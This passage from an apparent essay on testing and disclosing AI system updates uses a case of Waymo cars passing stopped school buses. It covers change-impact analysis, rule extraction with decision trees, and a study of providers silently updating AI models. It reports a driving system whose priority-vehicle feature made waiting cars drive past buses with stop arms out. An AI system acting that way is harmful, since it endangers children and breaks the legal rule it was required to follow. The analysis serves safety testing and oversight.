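Ebert and Weyrich proposed using change-impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat. Engineers first describe each component and how it interacts with the others. When something changes, a program locates the change, assembles the descriptions of the parts that the change could affect, and traces the consequences. It then selects the tests that cover those consequences with the least effort.

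For the August release, the chain would have been:

1. The new method changes the car's prediction of what the bus intends to do.
2. The prediction influences whether the car thinks it is obstructing the bus.
3. That judgment triggers the feature for priority vehicles.
4. The feature can make a waiting car move.

A program with this chain would have selected every scenario where a car waits near a priority vehicle, including one with a stopped school bus. Engineers could have run those scenarios before the release and found the conflict without involving any children.

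The method depends on the model including the chain. Ebert and Weyrich write that the method requires only a specification of the components and their intended interactions. But nobody intended the priority feature to override the duty to wait for a school bus, so a model that listed only intended interactions could have omitted that link.

Neural networks are also harder to recheck after an update. In a car built from separate components, a changed brake controller may affect only a few functions, but retraining a large network can alter all its weights, and an engineer cannot isolate the decisions that remain the same. Ebert and Weyrich acknowledge that classic traceability and regression testing will not work for such systems. After retraining, the safest choice is to repeat all the tests of the network's behavior.

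The model should also include people. If an update changes when the car requests help, it also changes what the remote assistants have to judge, so the tests should include assistants responding under ordinary time pressure.

### Comparing the car's rule with the required one

Ebert and Weyrich use the name "cognitive testing" both for this tracing of changes and for their proposal to extract rules from a system's behaviour and compare them with the required ones. For a school bus, the required rule might be:

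At every moment t, if the car has stopped for the bus and the stop arm is out, then speed(t) = 0.

An Austin district official inferred a rule by watching the cars. He said they treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. At a stop sign, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. Anyone can understand how this differs from the required rule without seeing the software.

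A program would try to do the same from many tests. Here are four invented ones:

| Test | Stop arm out for | Car seems to be in the way | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | No | Waits until the arm folds in |
| 2 | 40 seconds | No | Waits until the arm folds in |
| 3 | 6 seconds | Yes | Waits until the arm folds in |
| 4 | 40 seconds | Yes | Waits 10 seconds, then drives past |

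The program would extract "stay stopped while the arm is out" from the first three tests, which matches the required rule exactly. Only the fourth test reveals the exception. A tester could add a thousand tests in rain, fog and at dusk and still miss it if none of them included a long stop during which the car seemed to be in the way.

The comparison also has to use the real position of the stop arm, not the car's information about it. On 12 January, the car may have been following the rule "stay stopped if the signals are active", but it drove past because it had received the answer that they were inactive.

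The best-known evidence that extraction can work comes from games and simple control tasks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, introduced VIPER, a method that builds a decision tree, or series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a trained network's actions. It concentrates on situations where a wrong move would do serious harm to the result. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers proved that one of them could never lose a simplified version of the video game Pong.

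However, the proof applies to the tree, not to the network it imitates. This is enough if the tree replaces the network, as it could in the game. If the network continues to drive the car, the tree only describes it, and the tree can perform as well as the network while making different decisions.

Even a high rate of agreement can hide important differences. Suppose a tree and a network make the same decision in 99.5% of 10,000 moments on the road, and 50 of those moments involve a stopped school bus. The tree could differ from the network in all 50. A tester who wants to rely on the tree for school buses has to measure the agreement around school buses separately.

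Some newer research has moved away from extraction. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2025), Marton and colleagues train a decision tree directly, because converting a finished model into a tree can lose information. Their tasks were also small and far simpler than traffic. For a car that drives with a large network, an extracted rule is useful mainly as a hypothesis to test. If the rule is "drives on when in the way", an engineer can stage that situation and watch what the car does.

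### AI models that change under the same name

People can only check an update if they know it happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can tell when companies update the AI models they offer online. It covers the public documents and programming interfaces of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers, out of nine |
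|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the programming interface | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list showing which exact version each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the model in use is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic, the only provider in the fifth row, partly met the criterion. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, so they do not all describe the released model.

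A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available to customers for 19 months while replacing the model behind it in ten documented releases. OpenAI published detailed safety results for GPT-5 but did not say which of the dated versions available to customers had produced them. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by editing its standing instructions or adjusting a safety filter.

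Abraham and Bucknall showed that customers could not rule out that a provider had secretly swapped a model after testing it, though they did not show that any provider had done so. One author did the scoring from public material, and the other then audited the evidence. A private arrangement between a provider and a regulator would not have appeared in the results.

The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a type of code that changes if anyone alters the file. A tester can record the hash and later request exactly the same version. The tester still needs some trust that the host runs the version it names.

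Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider's duties should depend on what changed. A provider would log any change to a component, such as a filter, and update its documentation if the model's answers to a fixed set of questions shifted noticeably. A large change in the model's abilities or in what it refuses to do would require a full new evaluation. They admit that providers could tune their models to these questions, and suggest changing the questions regularly.

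The first duty would have required Waymo to put the new prediction method on record in August. The second might have revealed the method's effect, but only if the fixed set included a long wait beside a school bus.

### What to publish with an update

For validation to keep its value after release, the people who rely on it need to connect each result to a version, and each version to the changes and tests that came before it. In the school-bus case, a few facts would have answered most of the open questions:

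| What Waymo could publish | What outsiders could then judge |
|---|---|
| The software version in each incident | Whether the five November violations involved cars without the fix |
| What each update changed, and which behaviours Waymo expected it to affect | Whether Waymo had considered school buses before the August release |
| Which tests it repeated, and how often the old and new versions failed | What "successful validation" meant |
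| Encounters with stopped buses for each version, and the number of illegal passes | Whether the violation rate fell, and by how much |
| Which incidents involved a remote assistant, and what the assistant answered | Whether the software, the assistant or both needed correcting |

NHTSA requested nearly all of this information in December 2025, so Waymo should already have compiled much of it. Legal duties to monitor cars after release would not be enough on their own, because the reports may go only to the authorities.

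Waymo could describe an update without revealing its source code or the details of its prediction method. A statement such as "this update changes how the car predicts other road users and may affect when it moves off after waiting" would give competitors little help, but it would have given the Austin district a reason to watch its bus cameras in September. In November, a list of the cars that already had the fix would have shown the district whether the fix had failed or had not yet reached every car.
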